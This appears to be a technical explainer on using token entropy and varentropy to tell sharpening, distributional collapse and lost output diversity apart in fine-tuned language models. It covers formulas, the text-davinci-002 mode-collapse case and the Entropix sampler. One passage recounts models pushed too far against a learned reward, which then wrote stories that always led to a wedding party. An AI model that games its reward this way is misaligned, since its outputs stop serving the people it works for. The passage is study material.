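# Measuring entropy and varentropy to detect sharpening and lost diversity in fine-tuned language models

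## What entropy measures are asked to show after fine-tuning

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Entropy measures how widely those probabilities are spread. Fine-tuning trains a model further, for example to follow instructions or solve mathematics problems, and often concentrates the probabilities on fewer tokens, which lowers the entropy. Researchers compare entropy before and after fine-tuning to find out whether a model has become more predictable, collapsed onto a few outputs or lost variety.

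A fall in entropy is not enough to answer any of these questions. Entropy can fall without any change in how the model ranks possible next tokens, and it can rise even as the model's answers become much more alike.

### Tokens, temperature and surprisal

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books, code and documents, as the teaching slides of RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* describe it. The result is the base model. To write with it, a program draws one token at random in accordance with the probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the model again for a new set of probabilities, and draws again. The probability of a whole output is the product of these steps. For three tokens:

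p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

The bar means "given". Users can change the probabilities used for sampling through a setting called temperature. At temperature τ, the program raises each next-token probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses α in place of 1/τ in this formula. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares and rescales them to get 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105, which keeps their order but widens the gaps. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities.

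Surprisal is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a token, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Heads on a fair coin has probability 1/2 and a surprisal of 1 bit, while any face of a fair die has probability 1/6 and a surprisal of about 2.58 bits. Entropy is the average surprisal, with each outcome weighted by its probability, so the coin has an entropy of 1 bit and the die about 2.58 bits. If the die is loaded so that the six comes up half the time and the other five faces are equally likely, the six has a surprisal of 1 bit, each other face has about 3.32 bits, and the entropy falls to about 2.16 bits. Varentropy is the variance of surprisal, which is zero for the fair die and positive for the loaded one. Token entropy is calculated in the same way, using the tokens in the model's vocabulary as the possible outcomes.

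Entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which outcomes they belong to. A die loaded towards one has the same entropy as a die loaded equally heavily towards six. Measuring entropy after fine-tuning therefore can't show which tokens became more likely.

Entropy can also be high when the next token is fairly predictable. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a position with one clear favourite and many alternatives that are about equally unlikely. If one token has probability 0.8 and 1,024 others share the remaining 0.2 equally, the entropy is about 2.72 bits, which is higher than that of a fair die.

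### The main kinds of fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on examples of the behaviour the developer wants, usually prompts paired with good answers. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* treats SFT as the foundation for later methods and notes that 1,000 to 10,000 high-quality examples can be enough within one domain.

Preference tuning trains a language model using comparisons between outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge which outputs are better, and the developer trains a second model to predict those judgements. A reinforcement learning algorithm then raises the probability of outputs that the second model scores highly, often with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs.

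In reinforcement learning on checkable answers (RLVR), the model writes a complete solution, and a program replaces human judgement by marking the final answer right or wrong. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) describes this set-up for mathematics and programming. GRPO, the most common algorithm, scores each solution by comparing it with other solutions to the same problem, and gives every token in the solution the same credit.

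Developers often run all of these in sequence. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines one example, the 7-billion-parameter size of Olmo 3, an openly released model family. The "Think" version of Olmo 3 went through SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other models, then DPO on about 200,000 pairs, then reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. A separate version, RL-Zero, received reinforcement learning straight after pretraining. Because the developers published the model at every stage, outsiders can compare neighbouring stages, which is rarely possible with commercial models.

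All of these methods raise the probability of some outputs and, because probabilities must add up to one, lower the probability of others. This tends to reduce entropy when the outputs that gain probability were already likely, but can increase it when they were rare.

### Sharpening, collapse and lost diversity

Researchers cite a fall in entropy as evidence for three different claims. Sharpening means that training moved probability towards outputs the base model already favoured. Distributional collapse means that the model's outputs now concentrate on a small part of what it could produce before. A loss of output diversity means that complete outputs to the same prompt differ less from each other, in wording or in meaning. The three often occur together, so people use the terms interchangeably, but each can occur without the others.

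The temperature example above is sharpening without collapse. Entropy falls from 1.49 to 1.23 bits and the most likely token becomes more likely, but all three tokens still appear regularly. Karan and Du claim something similar for whole outputs. Without any training, they sampled from a base model using a method meant to favour outputs in proportion to a power of the probability the model assigns them. They report that single-attempt accuracy came close to or exceeded that of reinforcement learning, and that repeated samples did not lose diversity. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) dispute what such results show in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, so the larger claim about reasoning remains open. They argue that these samplers succeed by picking out high-probability sequences and do not reproduce the intended distribution. When they fine-tuned a model to match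 that distribution more faithfully, the gains were noisy and confined to certain models and tasks.

The best-known example of collapse without sharpening is a request for a random number. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) compared two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and the fine-tuned text-davinci-002, on a prompt for an integer between 0 and 100. Davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight peak at 42. Text-davinci-002 had a pronounced peak at 97, and its ranking of the numbers appeared unrelated to davinci's. Sharpening would instead have made the peak at 42 taller. One prompt is weak evidence, and davinci was probably not the model OpenAI built text-davinci-002 from. But the more likely candidate, code-davinci-002, gave number predictions much like davinci's, so the choice of base model probably does not explain the difference.

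Diversity can shrink without a fall in token entropy. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) drew 32 responses per question on mathematics benchmarks, averaged token entropy over each response, and separately computed the entropy of the final answers. For ProRL, a model trained with RLVR, average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. For DAPO-32B, token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 while answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61. The two measures can move in opposite directions because token entropy includes variation in phrasing, and many phrasings can lead to the same answer. Both measures fell for three other models in the study. The loss of answer diversity was not a defect in itself, since ProRL's accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4% and there is no reason to want varied answers to a question with one correct answer.

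Fine-tuning can make a model's outputs more varied in wording but less varied in meaning, so claims about diversity need to specify which was measured. Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 outputs per prompt on a creative-writing task. They scored variety of wording by counting distinct word sequences, and variety of meaning by measuring how far apart the outputs lay in a numerical representation of their content. From the base model to Olmo 3 Think, the wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the meaning score fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

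### How text-davinci-002 acquired the wrong cause

The comparison that produced the number 97 comes from "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", a post that Conjecture, an AI safety company, published on 8 November 2022. Its author, who writes as Janus, used "mode collapse" to mean strong biases towards particular completions. The term was already in use for image generators that keep producing the same few pictures.

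When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply every time at temperature 1, often assigning individual tokens a probability above 99%. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9, the text stayed close to the usual reply at first but soon broke down into nonsense. When Janus changed words in the middle of a reply and let the model continue, the text often returned to the same closing sentence. Janus concluded from these results that fine-tuning had done something more complicated than lower the effective temperature. That conclusion does not depend on which training method was responsible.

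The title did depend on it, and OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Eleven days after the original post, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* announced the error, and a commenter pointed to OpenAI's new description of the method. OpenAI called it FeedME, and it consisted of supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had given 7 out of 7. OpenAI did train the model's successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF.

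Many people mistakenly believed that text-davinci-002 had been trained with RLHF. Janus could not remember adopting the belief, and suspected that people had taken silence from those who seemed likely to know as confirmation. OpenAI's labels added to the confusion. The company listed text-davinci-002 under "InstructGPT", the name of the models in its paper on RLHF, and a later answer on Microsoft Learn's *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?* repeated that label. The belief also fit the theory. Pretraining rewards a model for keeping as much uncertainty as the data warrants, whereas reinforcement learning pushes it towards whatever scores best, so very low entropy looked like a result of reinforcement learning. *Mysteries of mode collapse* names this fit as one source of its author's confidence.

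RLHF remained a possible cause after the correction. The post also described models that OpenAI had pushed too far against a learned reward. According to an anecdote from the researcher Paul Christiano, one such model wrote stories that always led to a wedding party. RLHF may also have indirectly influenced text-davinci-002. Jan Leike of OpenAI told a commenter that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with few if any from base models. He did not specify how OpenAI had trained those models. If some were RLHF models with the same habits, supervised fine-tuning would have passed those habits on to text-davinci-002.

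In March 2023 other researchers at Conjecture compared the base model, code-davinci-002, with both fine-tuned models, a comparison needed to support the original post's title. Text-davinci-003, the RLHF model, did not settle on 97. Over four prompts, two from the original post and two new ones, the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy. The researchers argued that nobody had given a strong reason why RLHF should cause more collapse than other fine-tuning, since RLHF usually includes a penalty for departing from the starting model and ordinary fine-tuning usually does not. Their evidence was also limited. All four prompts asked for a number, OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only some tokens, and measuring entropy at a single position would not reveal that a model ends all its stories at a wedding. They acknowledged that OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which appeared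 after they wrote the post, did show an RLHF model with lower entropy.

Some writing still repeats the attribution despite the correction. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on gwern.net, introduces the phenomenon as a side effect of preference learning, though its definition also includes instruction tuning. The mistake in 2022 was to infer a cause from the pattern, because text-davinci-002 differed from davinci in its base model, fine-tuning data and training method, and comparing the two could not show which of these was responsible. Isolating one cause requires a matched control, a model fine-tuned in the same way except for the factor being tested. The data may matter as well as the method. Karouzos and colleagues compared Olmo 3 Think with a sister version, Instruct, which went through the same sequence of methods on different data. Supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base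 model's diversity of meaning in Think and 38% in Instruct, and DPO removed a further 4 and 23 percentage points, respectively.

### The order of work

An analyst starts a comparison by computing the surprisal, token entropy and varentropy of one generated token. The analyst then chooses which model to compare, on which prompts and at which sampling settings, which are the choices that went wrong with text-davinci-002. It makes sense to combine token values into a figure for whole outputs only after making these choices, because different ways of averaging can give different answers.

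How to interpret an entropy difference depends on the training, because instruction and preference tuning, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and training on narrow or self-generated text lower entropy for different reasons. To support a claim of sharpening, the analyst has to check which outputs the base model already favoured. A claim of lost diversity requires comparing complete outputs with one another. If the analyst found the entropy difference while exploring the data, the finding is exploratory and needs a final confirmatory test on fresh outputs, with the hypothesis, measure and decision rule fixed beforehand.

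## Computing entropy and varentropy for one generated token

Before the program draws the token at each position in a text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, which is higher for likelier tokens. The entropy and varentropy at that position depend only on these logits and the temperature.

### From logits to the two measures

To turn logits into probabilities, the program exponentiates each one and divides by the sum, an operation called softmax. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning, includes the temperature τ in the formula:

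p_j = exp(z_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(z_k / τ)

Here z_j is the logit of token j, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Token entropy H and varentropy V, the mean and variance of the surprisals, are then:

H = E[−log p] = −Σ_j p_j log p_j

V = Var[−log p] = Σ_j p_j (−log p_j − H)²

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, with logits 2.000, 1.307, 0.614 and 0.614. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 3.70, 1.85 and 1.85, which sum to 14.78, so the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. Entropy is the mean surprisal, weighted by probability, which is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75 bits. The surprisals differ from this mean by −0.75, 0.25, 1.25 and 1.25 bits. Squaring these differences and weighting them by the same probabilities gives a varentropy of 0.69 bits².

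Varentropy has squared units, so its square root, here 0.83 bits, is easier to compare with the entropy. Most software uses natural logarithms and returns nats. Dividing entropy by 0.693 and varentropy by 0.480, the square of 0.693, converts them to bits. A token with zero probability contributes nothing to either sum. Computing log-probabilities directly from the logits is safer than taking logarithms of probabilities that the computer may have rounded to zero.

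Both measures describe the whole distribution, so they do not depend on which token the program draws. If it draws the third token in the example, that token's surprisal is 3 bits, but the entropy at the position is still 1.75 bits. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* makes this distinction explicit and applies it to a model learning from text that another model generated. The entropy comes from the probabilities of the model that is learning.

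*What Comes Next?* (2023) explains that the average surprisal of samples from a model's own distribution is an unbiased estimate of its entropy, unless a sampling method such as top-p or top-k has cut off the unlikely outcomes. When the estimate uses only one drawn token, its variance is the varentropy. An analyst who has all the logits can compute the entropy directly.

Commercial interfaces often withhold most token probabilities. When *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) appeared, OpenAI and DeepSeek exposed log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, and the paper describes entropies computed from them as probably slight underestimates. That is reasonable if the top 20 hold nearly all the probability, but otherwise the error can be large. The earlier distribution, with one token at 0.8 and 1,024 equally unlikely alternatives, has an entropy of 2.72 bits and a varentropy of 23.04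 bits². An analyst who saw only the top 20 tokens and rescaled them to sum to one would get 0.06 bits and 0.66 bits². Varentropy is especially sensitive to the missing tokens because very unlikely tokens have large surprisals, which the formula squares. An analyst can run an openly released model and read every logit.

### Where varentropy comes from

Varentropy began in the theory of data compression. Shannon's source coding theorem implies that long messages need, on average, at least as many bits per symbol as the entropy of their source. Kontoyiannis (1997), in *Second-Order Noiseless Source Coding Theorems*, asked how far the compressed length of an individual message departs from that average. The main result covers Markov chains, sources in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. Even under the most efficient code, the lengths fluctuate around the entropy in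 a bell curve, with a variance per symbol of

σ² = lim (1/n) Var(−log₂ P(X₁, …, X_n))

as the message length n grows. Kontoyiannis called σ² the "minimal coding variance". For independent symbols it is simply the variance of one symbol's surprisal.

The paper does not use the word varentropy, which appears in Kontoyiannis and Verdú's *Lossless Data Compression at Finite Blocklengths* (2012; journal version 2014). *Asymptotic Estimates in Information Theory with Non-Vanishing Error Probabilities* (2015) calls the same quantity source dispersion.

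Compression also shows what varentropy adds to entropy. Suppose someone wants to allow enough space for a compressed file of n independent symbols, and will accept a probability ε that the file doesn't fit. Kontoyiannis and Verdú show that the space needed is approximately

nH + σ√n · Q⁻¹(ε) − ½ log₂ n

where Q⁻¹(ε) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability ε. One of their examples is a coin with a bias of 0.11, whose entropy is about 0.5 bits per flip. For 1,000 flips the entropy is about 500 bits, but the formula gives about 533 bits if at most one file in ten may overflow. The extra space comes from the varentropy term.

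Two sources with the same entropy can therefore have very different varentropies. *Analysis and applications of the residual varentropy of random lifetimes* (Di Crescenzo and Paolillo, 2020) compares a source with three outcomes, with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, to a source with two outcomes, with probabilities of about 0.663 and 0.337. Both have an entropy of 0.92 bits, but the varentropy is 1.44 bits² for the three-outcome source and 0.21 bits² for the two-outcome source. Entropy is therefore a much better guide to the length of a single coded message from the two-outcome source.

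Varentropy was little known outside information theory until October 2024, when xjdr-alt's open-source project *entropix* introduced it to users of language models. Entropix is a sampler, the part of a program that draws the next token, and it uses both entropy and varentropy to determine how to draw it.

### How the measures respond to sharpening

Lowering the temperature τ is the simplest way to sharpen a distribution. With β standing for the power 1/τ, the four-token example gives:

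| Power β | Temperature | Probabilities | Entropy (bits) | Varentropy (bits²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.369, 0.261, 0.185, 0.185 | 1.94 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | 1.75 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.727, 0.182, 0.045, 0.045 | 1.19 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.934, 0.058, 0.004, 0.004 | 0.39 | 1.32 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.996, 0.004, 0.00002, 0.00002 | 0.04 | 0.26 |

Entropy falls at every step. Varentropy rises to a maximum of about 1.78 bits² near a power of 2.5, then falls towards zero. It rises at first because a higher power widens the gaps between surprisals. The gap between the first and third tokens, for example, grows from 2 bits at power 1 to 8 bits at power 4. Varentropy later falls because sharpening also lowers the probabilities of the unlikely tokens, which eventually become too small for the wider gaps to add much to it.

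An analyst therefore can't determine from varentropy alone whether a distribution has become sharper. A varentropy of 1.32 bits² occurs near a power of 1.55, where the entropy is about 1.45 bits, and again at a power of 4, where the entropy is 0.39 bits. If varentropy went up after fine-tuning, the distribution may have sharpened from a fairly flat start or flattened from a very peaked one.

The two measures have an exact relationship along this path. Write the sharpened distribution as

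p_β(x) = p(x)^β / Z(β), where Z(β) = Σ p(x)^β

Its surprisals are −β ln p(x) + ln Z(β), and averaging them gives the entropy in nats:

H = ln Z(β) − β E_β[ln p]

The subscript means that the average uses the sharpened probabilities. Now differentiate with respect to β. The derivative of ln Z(β) is E_β[ln p], which cancels one of the two terms that the product rule produces from β E_β[ln p]. This leaves

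dH/dβ = −β · d(E_β[ln p])/dβ = −β Var_β(ln p)

The last step holds because increasing β shifts weight towards outcomes with a high ln p, and the average of ln p rises at a rate equal to its variance. The surprisals of the sharpened distribution are −β ln p plus a constant, so their variance is V = β² Var_β(ln p). Substituting gives dH/dβ = −V/β, or

dH/d(ln β) = −V

Varentropy is thus the rate at which entropy falls per proportional increase in β. With entropy in bits and varentropy V in bits², the rate is 0.48 V bits per doubling of β. In the example, varentropy averages about 1.17 bits² as β doubles from 1 to 2, so entropy should fall by 0.48 × 1.17 = 0.56 bits, which matches the fall from 1.75 to 1.19 bits.

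Since variance is never negative, this kind of sharpening cannot raise entropy. It leaves entropy unchanged only if every token with non-zero probability is equally likely.

The relationship also explains why the same change in temperature can change the entropy of two distributions by different amounts, even when they start with equal entropy. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.9 reduces the entropy of Di Crescenzo and Paolillo's 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 distribution from 0.92 to 0.81 bits, while the entropy of their two-outcome distribution only falls to 0.90. Changing the sampling temperature can therefore increase or decrease the difference in entropy between two models without any change to the models themselves.

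Fine-tuning does not have to follow this path. If it moves probability to a token the base model ranked low, the base model's varentropy does not predict how entropy will change.

### The four-way reading

Entropix sorts positions into four cases by whether entropy and varentropy are low or high. *Entropix* (2024), a blog post by an outside reader of the project, quotes the code with its numerical thresholds:

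| Entropy, varentropy | Condition in the code | What the sampler does |
|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Entropy below 0.1, varentropy below 0.1 | Takes the most likely token |
| Low, high | Entropy below 5, varentropy above 5 | "Branches" |
| High, low | Entropy above 3, varentropy below 0.1 | Inserts a token meant to prompt further reasoning, or raises the temperature if that token was the last one |
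| High, high | Entropy above 5, varentropy above 5 | Draws at a much higher temperature from a narrower set of tokens |

The thresholds overlap, so an entropy of 4 counts as low for branching and high for inserting a token. Positions that meet none of the conditions go to a fifth routine, which draws five samples and scores them.

Each case has a popular interpretation. The project's own description associates high varentropy with forks in the path and a model weighing very different futures. *Entropix* interprets low entropy with high varentropy as some confidence but several viable options. *What is entropix doing?*, Kellogg's blog post of 10 October 2024, explains that the model is confident but the surrounding landscape is rugged, so the text may go wrong a few tokens later.

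The scheme's treatment of low varentropy is sound. As Kontoyiannis and Verdú note, varentropy is zero only if all possible outcomes are equally likely. Entropy then determines how many there are, so zero bits means one certain token and 5 bits means 32 equally likely tokens. The code would insert its extra token in the 32-token case, which fits the idea that the model has no preference among many options.

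The scheme is wrong to treat high varentropy as a sign of a choice between rival tokens. Two tokens with probability 0.5 each are the clearest example of such a choice, but their varentropy is zero, and with an entropy of 1 bit they match none of the four conditions. A distribution with one token at 0.8 and 1,024 unlikely alternatives has a clear favourite and no rival, yet its varentropy of 23.04 bits² puts it in the branching case. The square root of that varentropy, which has the same units as entropy, is 4.8 bits, still larger than the distribution's entropy of 2.72 bits.

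For one favourite with probability p and m equally unlikely alternatives, the varentropy has a simple form:

V = p(1 − p) · [log₂(mp / (1 − p))]²

Varentropy depends heavily on m, the number of tokens in the tail, and much less on the number of top candidates. If one token has probability 0.9 and 1,024 others share the remaining 0.1, varentropy is 15.6 bits². Splitting the top token into two equally likely tokens of 0.45 each lowers it to 13.3 bits². For three outcomes, Di Crescenzo and Paolillo found that varentropy peaks when one outcome dominates, with probability 0.877, and the others have 0.062 each.

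A long tail can also keep a near-certain token out of the first case. If the most likely token has probability 0.999 and 1,024 others share the rest equally, entropy is 0.02 bits, but varentropy is 0.40 bits², four times the threshold. These classifications hold whether the thresholds are in bits or nats.

Kellogg's post also compares varentropy to a slope that points downhill towards lower entropy. Such a slope exists, but it describes how entropy changes with the power β. Varentropy at one position is computed from one set of next-token probabilities, so it doesn't measure how uncertain the model will be several tokens later. To find that out, the program has to generate those tokens and measure again.

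A month later Kellogg (2024), in the Bluesky thread *entropix*, shared plots of entropy against varentropy for two models. Points from Qwen 2.5 7B Coder, a programming model, fell along fairly clear curves, while those from Llama 3.1 8B were more scattered. Kellogg took the curves as a sign that Qwen and Entropix would work well together for writing code. The way entropy and varentropy are defined may explain at least part of the pattern. When only two tokens have non-negligible probability, entropy determines varentropy. Varentropy is zero when one token is certain, rises to about 0.91 bits² when the likelier token has probability 0.92, and returns to zero when the two are equally likely. A model that often chooses between two tokens would therefore produce such a curve regardless of the quality of its answers.

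The sampler's results don't confirm the interpretation of the four cases either. The project page called its initial evaluation results "incredible" but gave no figures, and warned that the software was unfinished. On 20 October 2024 Kellogg, in *Why is entropix important?*, acknowledged that there was no paper and that the enthusiasm had come before anyone could make claims with certainty. *Cautious Next Token Prediction* (2025), which proposes another entropy-based sampler, describes Entropix as concurrent work and leaves a comparison to future work. Even a good result would not confirm the interpretation, because it could come from the changed sampling settings. In the code that *Entropix* quotes, "branching" only raises the temperature, adjusts how many tokens are eligible and continues along a single path.

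High varentropy is therefore a reason to look at the token probabilities directly when comparing models before and after fine-tuning. Listing the top few tokens and the total probability of the rest will show whether the probability is split among a few likely tokens or concentrated on one, with the remainder spread over many unlikely tokens.

### Variance within a position and between positions

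Token entropy also varies from one position to the next, often sharply. *The Stable Entropy Hypothesis and Entropy-Aware Decoding* (2023) suggests several causes, including set phrases, punctuation, function words and words that the tokeniser splits into pieces. After the first piece of a long word, the next piece may be almost certain. The variance of token entropy across positions measures this variation, whereas varentropy is computed at a single position.

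*Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) relies on the variance of entropy across positions. It explores more continuations where entropy is high and fewer where it is low. The paper gives a theorem that, with a large enough budget, this beats a fixed allocation whenever entropy varies between steps. Entropy can vary this way even if varentropy is zero at every step, as in a text that alternates between steps with one certain token and steps with four equally likely tokens.

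Some authors use the word varentropy for yet another quantity. *ODAR* (2026), which routes questions to different reasoning procedures, takes the log-probability of each token that the model actually drew and computes the variance along the whole output. This pools variation within positions with variation between them. The law of total variance separates the two:

Var(surprisal) = E[V_t] + Var(H_t)

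Here t is a position chosen at random, and the program samples the token at that position from the same probabilities it uses to compute surprisal. The first term is the average varentropy, and the second is the variance of token entropy across positions.

Confusing the pooled variance with varentropy can reverse a conclusion about whether varentropy rose or fell. Suppose a text has two positions, both with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The average varentropy is 0.69 bits², and because the entropies are equal, the pooled variance is also 0.69 bits². Fine-tuning then makes the first position certain and leaves the second unchanged. The average varentropy halves to 0.34 bits². But the entropies are now 0 and 1.75 bits, and adding their variance of 0.77 bits² to the average varentropy raises the pooled variance to 1.11 bits².

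The same problem arises in interpreting *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024), in which researchers sampled completions of up to 50 tokens from fine-tuned models, starting from the first three words of each of 500 news texts. When models were fine-tuned without regularisation (a penalty that restrains training), the variance of surprisal across tokens tended to be higher than for the pretrained models, and the text was more repetitive. This is evidence about how evenly the text spreads its information, but it does not mean that varentropy rose. The surprisals also came from a separate small model, Pythia-70m, so the decomposition above does not apply directly to these figures.

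Averaging varentropy over positions does not give the varentropy of whole outputs either. The expected entropies of successive tokens sum to the entropy of the sequence, but Kontoyiannis and Verdú point out that varentropy has no such rule in general, even for simple Markov chains. For example, suppose a model first chooses between two equally likely tokens. One fully determines the second token, and the other leaves four equally likely options. Varentropy is zero at every position, but the complete outputs have a surprisal of 1 bit half the time and 3 bits the other half, a variance of 1 bit². The per-token values miss this variance because it comes from the first choice's effect on how uncertain the second position is.

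Researchers also compute entropy from values inside the model. Attention weights, which control how much a model draws on each earlier position, sum to one and so have an entropy. The Entropix code uses attention entropy to adjust its temperature and the set of eligible tokens. Other studies measure the entropy of internal representations, or convert the state of a middle layer into provisional next-token probabilities and measure their entropy. These measures can help explain how a model reaches its output, but they can't replace token entropy, because a model can place nearly all its attention on one earlier word and still spread its probability over many possible next tokens.

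## Choosing the comparison model, prompts and sampling settings

An entropy value for a fine-tuned model means little without another value to compare it to. The size of the difference between the two values, and sometimes its direction, depends on the baseline, the input text and how tokens are sampled.

### A base model, a matched control or human text

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model, the usual baseline, measures the effect of everything that happened after pretraining. Attributing the effect to one ingredient requires a matched control. In *Shorthand for Thought*, Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026) added 250 "supertokens", each standing for a frequent phrase such as "Let's check", to the vocabularies of three reasoning models and fine-tuned the models to use them. Solutions then used 8.1% fewer tokens on average. In controls that received the same fine-tuning without the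 new vocabulary, the reduction was only 0.47%, so the extra training alone explains very little of the change.

Comparing a model with human text shows whether the model is more or less predictable than people are. But human text comes without probabilities, and most passages have only one human continuation, so nobody can directly compute the entropy of the continuations people might have written.

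Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, used the model's own probabilities instead. They compared the model's entropy per token on text it generated with its log loss on human text, which is the average surprisal it assigns to that text. A model is "entropy calibrated" if the two are equal. They tested base models with up to 72 billion parameters from four families (Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5). They prompted each model with 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story or a solution to a programming problem, using 5,000 examples of each kind, and had it continue for up to 1,024 tokens.

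Log loss stayed level or fell slightly over the course of the human text, while the entropy of the generated text was higher and kept rising. Larger models were barely better calibrated on prose. Calibration error scaled as model size to the power of about −0.05 for the two prose datasets and −0.3 for code, so doubling the size would cut it by about 3% and 19%, respectively.

By this standard, base models are too unpredictable, and a fall in entropy after fine-tuning can bring a model closer to human text. Instruction tuning generally lowered entropy, and in the largest models it lowered it too far, to below log loss. It also raised log loss, meaning the tuned models gave less probability to human text. Calibration is a weak standard unless log loss is considered too, because a model that gave every token the same probability would be perfectly calibrated but would write gibberish.

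Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, compared models with the text they had learned from. They took passages from the training data of OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, usually a prefix of three tokens and a continuation of two, and had each model continue from the same prefixes. They then turned the texts into embeddings, numerical representations of their content. From the similarities between embeddings they computed an entropy for the prefix-continuation pairs and subtracted the entropy of the prefixes alone. The exponential of the result is an effective number of distinguishable continuations. With 20,000 pairs, the results were:

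| Continuations | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 338.6 | 262.6 | 260.0 |
| Model, sampling from all tokens | 297.3 | 241.8 | 238.5 |
| Model, sampling from the top 90% of probability | 287.3 | 232.2 | 229.6 |
| Model, always taking the most likely token | 218.9 | 176.4 | 179.4 |

Even when sampling from all tokens, the models produced continuations that were 8% to 12% less diverse than their training data. The gap persisted with continuations of up to 64 tokens and was again 12% for the larger OLMo-3-7B. A simple word count showed the same pattern as the embeddings, with the effective number of countries named being 54.4 in OLMo's training continuations and 41.9 in the model's own.

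The three models in the table are base models, so fine-tuning cannot have caused their shortfall. An analyst who compares a fine-tuned model only with human text may therefore blame fine-tuning for a gap that already existed after pretraining. Measuring the base model as well avoids this mistake.

Base models look too unpredictable in one study and not varied enough in the other, but the two studies measured different things. Cao and colleagues measured token entropy, which rises when a model gives some probability to thousands of unsuitable tokens, and found that their highest-entropy outputs were incoherent. Wu and Farnia measured how widely the content of short continuations was spread across a whole sample. A model can give too much probability to nonsense and still give too little to many sensible continuations. Raising the temperature does not fix the second problem. OLMo needed a temperature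 of about 1.9 to match the entropy of its training data, and a separate language model then assigned its continuations lower probability than the real ones.

### Whose text the models read

In the simplest design, each model generates text and the analyst computes the model's token entropy along that text. Zhao and colleagues did this with the reasoning model QwQ-32B on 10,000 solutions containing 115 million tokens. Entropy averaged 1.27 bits outside the stock phrases that became supertokens, and 1.03 bits on the tokens that completed those phrases. These figures describe QwQ-32B on its own text, and the researchers checked separately whether the pattern held for other models.

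When there are two models, this design mixes a change in the probabilities with a change in the contexts. Let H(M, T) be the average token entropy of model M over text T. B is the base model, F is the fine-tuned model, and T_B and T_F are the texts they generate. Then:

H(F, T_F) − H(B, T_B) = [H(F, T_B) − H(B, T_B)] + [H(F, T_F) − H(F, T_B)]

The first bracket compares the two models on the same text. The second keeps the model fixed and changes the text.

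Suppose half of a base model's tokens are in prose, with an average entropy of 2 bits, and half are in lists, with an average of 0.5 bits. Its overall average is 1.25 bits. Fine-tuning raises the share of tokens in lists to 90% but leaves the model's probabilities within prose and within lists unchanged. The overall average falls to 0.65 bits, and nearly all of the fall is in the second bracket. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) found a similar effect in real models. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, they report that starting a base model's output with a few words in a fine-tuned model's style lowered its entropy.

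Giving both models the same text isolates the first bracket, but the text may be unnatural for one of them. A chat model would rarely produce a base model's rambling story, so its entropy on that story may have little to do with its entropy when it writes normally. Running both models on both texts is the best remedy. If the fine-tuned model has lower entropy on each, its probabilities have become more concentrated in both kinds of context. If the sign of the difference changes between the texts, which model has lower entropy depends on the context.

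When comparing models on the same text, the analyst has to compute token entropy from each model's full set of next-token probabilities. Averaging the surprisal of the tokens that appear in the text gives log loss, which can move in the opposite direction from entropy, as it did after instruction tuning in the calibration study.

A smaller mismatch can arise even when a model scores its own text. Cao and colleagues generated text with unrounded model weights but computed log-probabilities with weights rounded to 4 bits to save memory. When one version generates the tokens and the other scores them, the average surprisal exceeds the first version's entropy by the divergence between the two versions.

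### Temperature and truncation

Sampling settings affect which tokens the program draws, and therefore which contexts the model reaches. They also change the entropy at each position if the analyst computes it from the adjusted probabilities.

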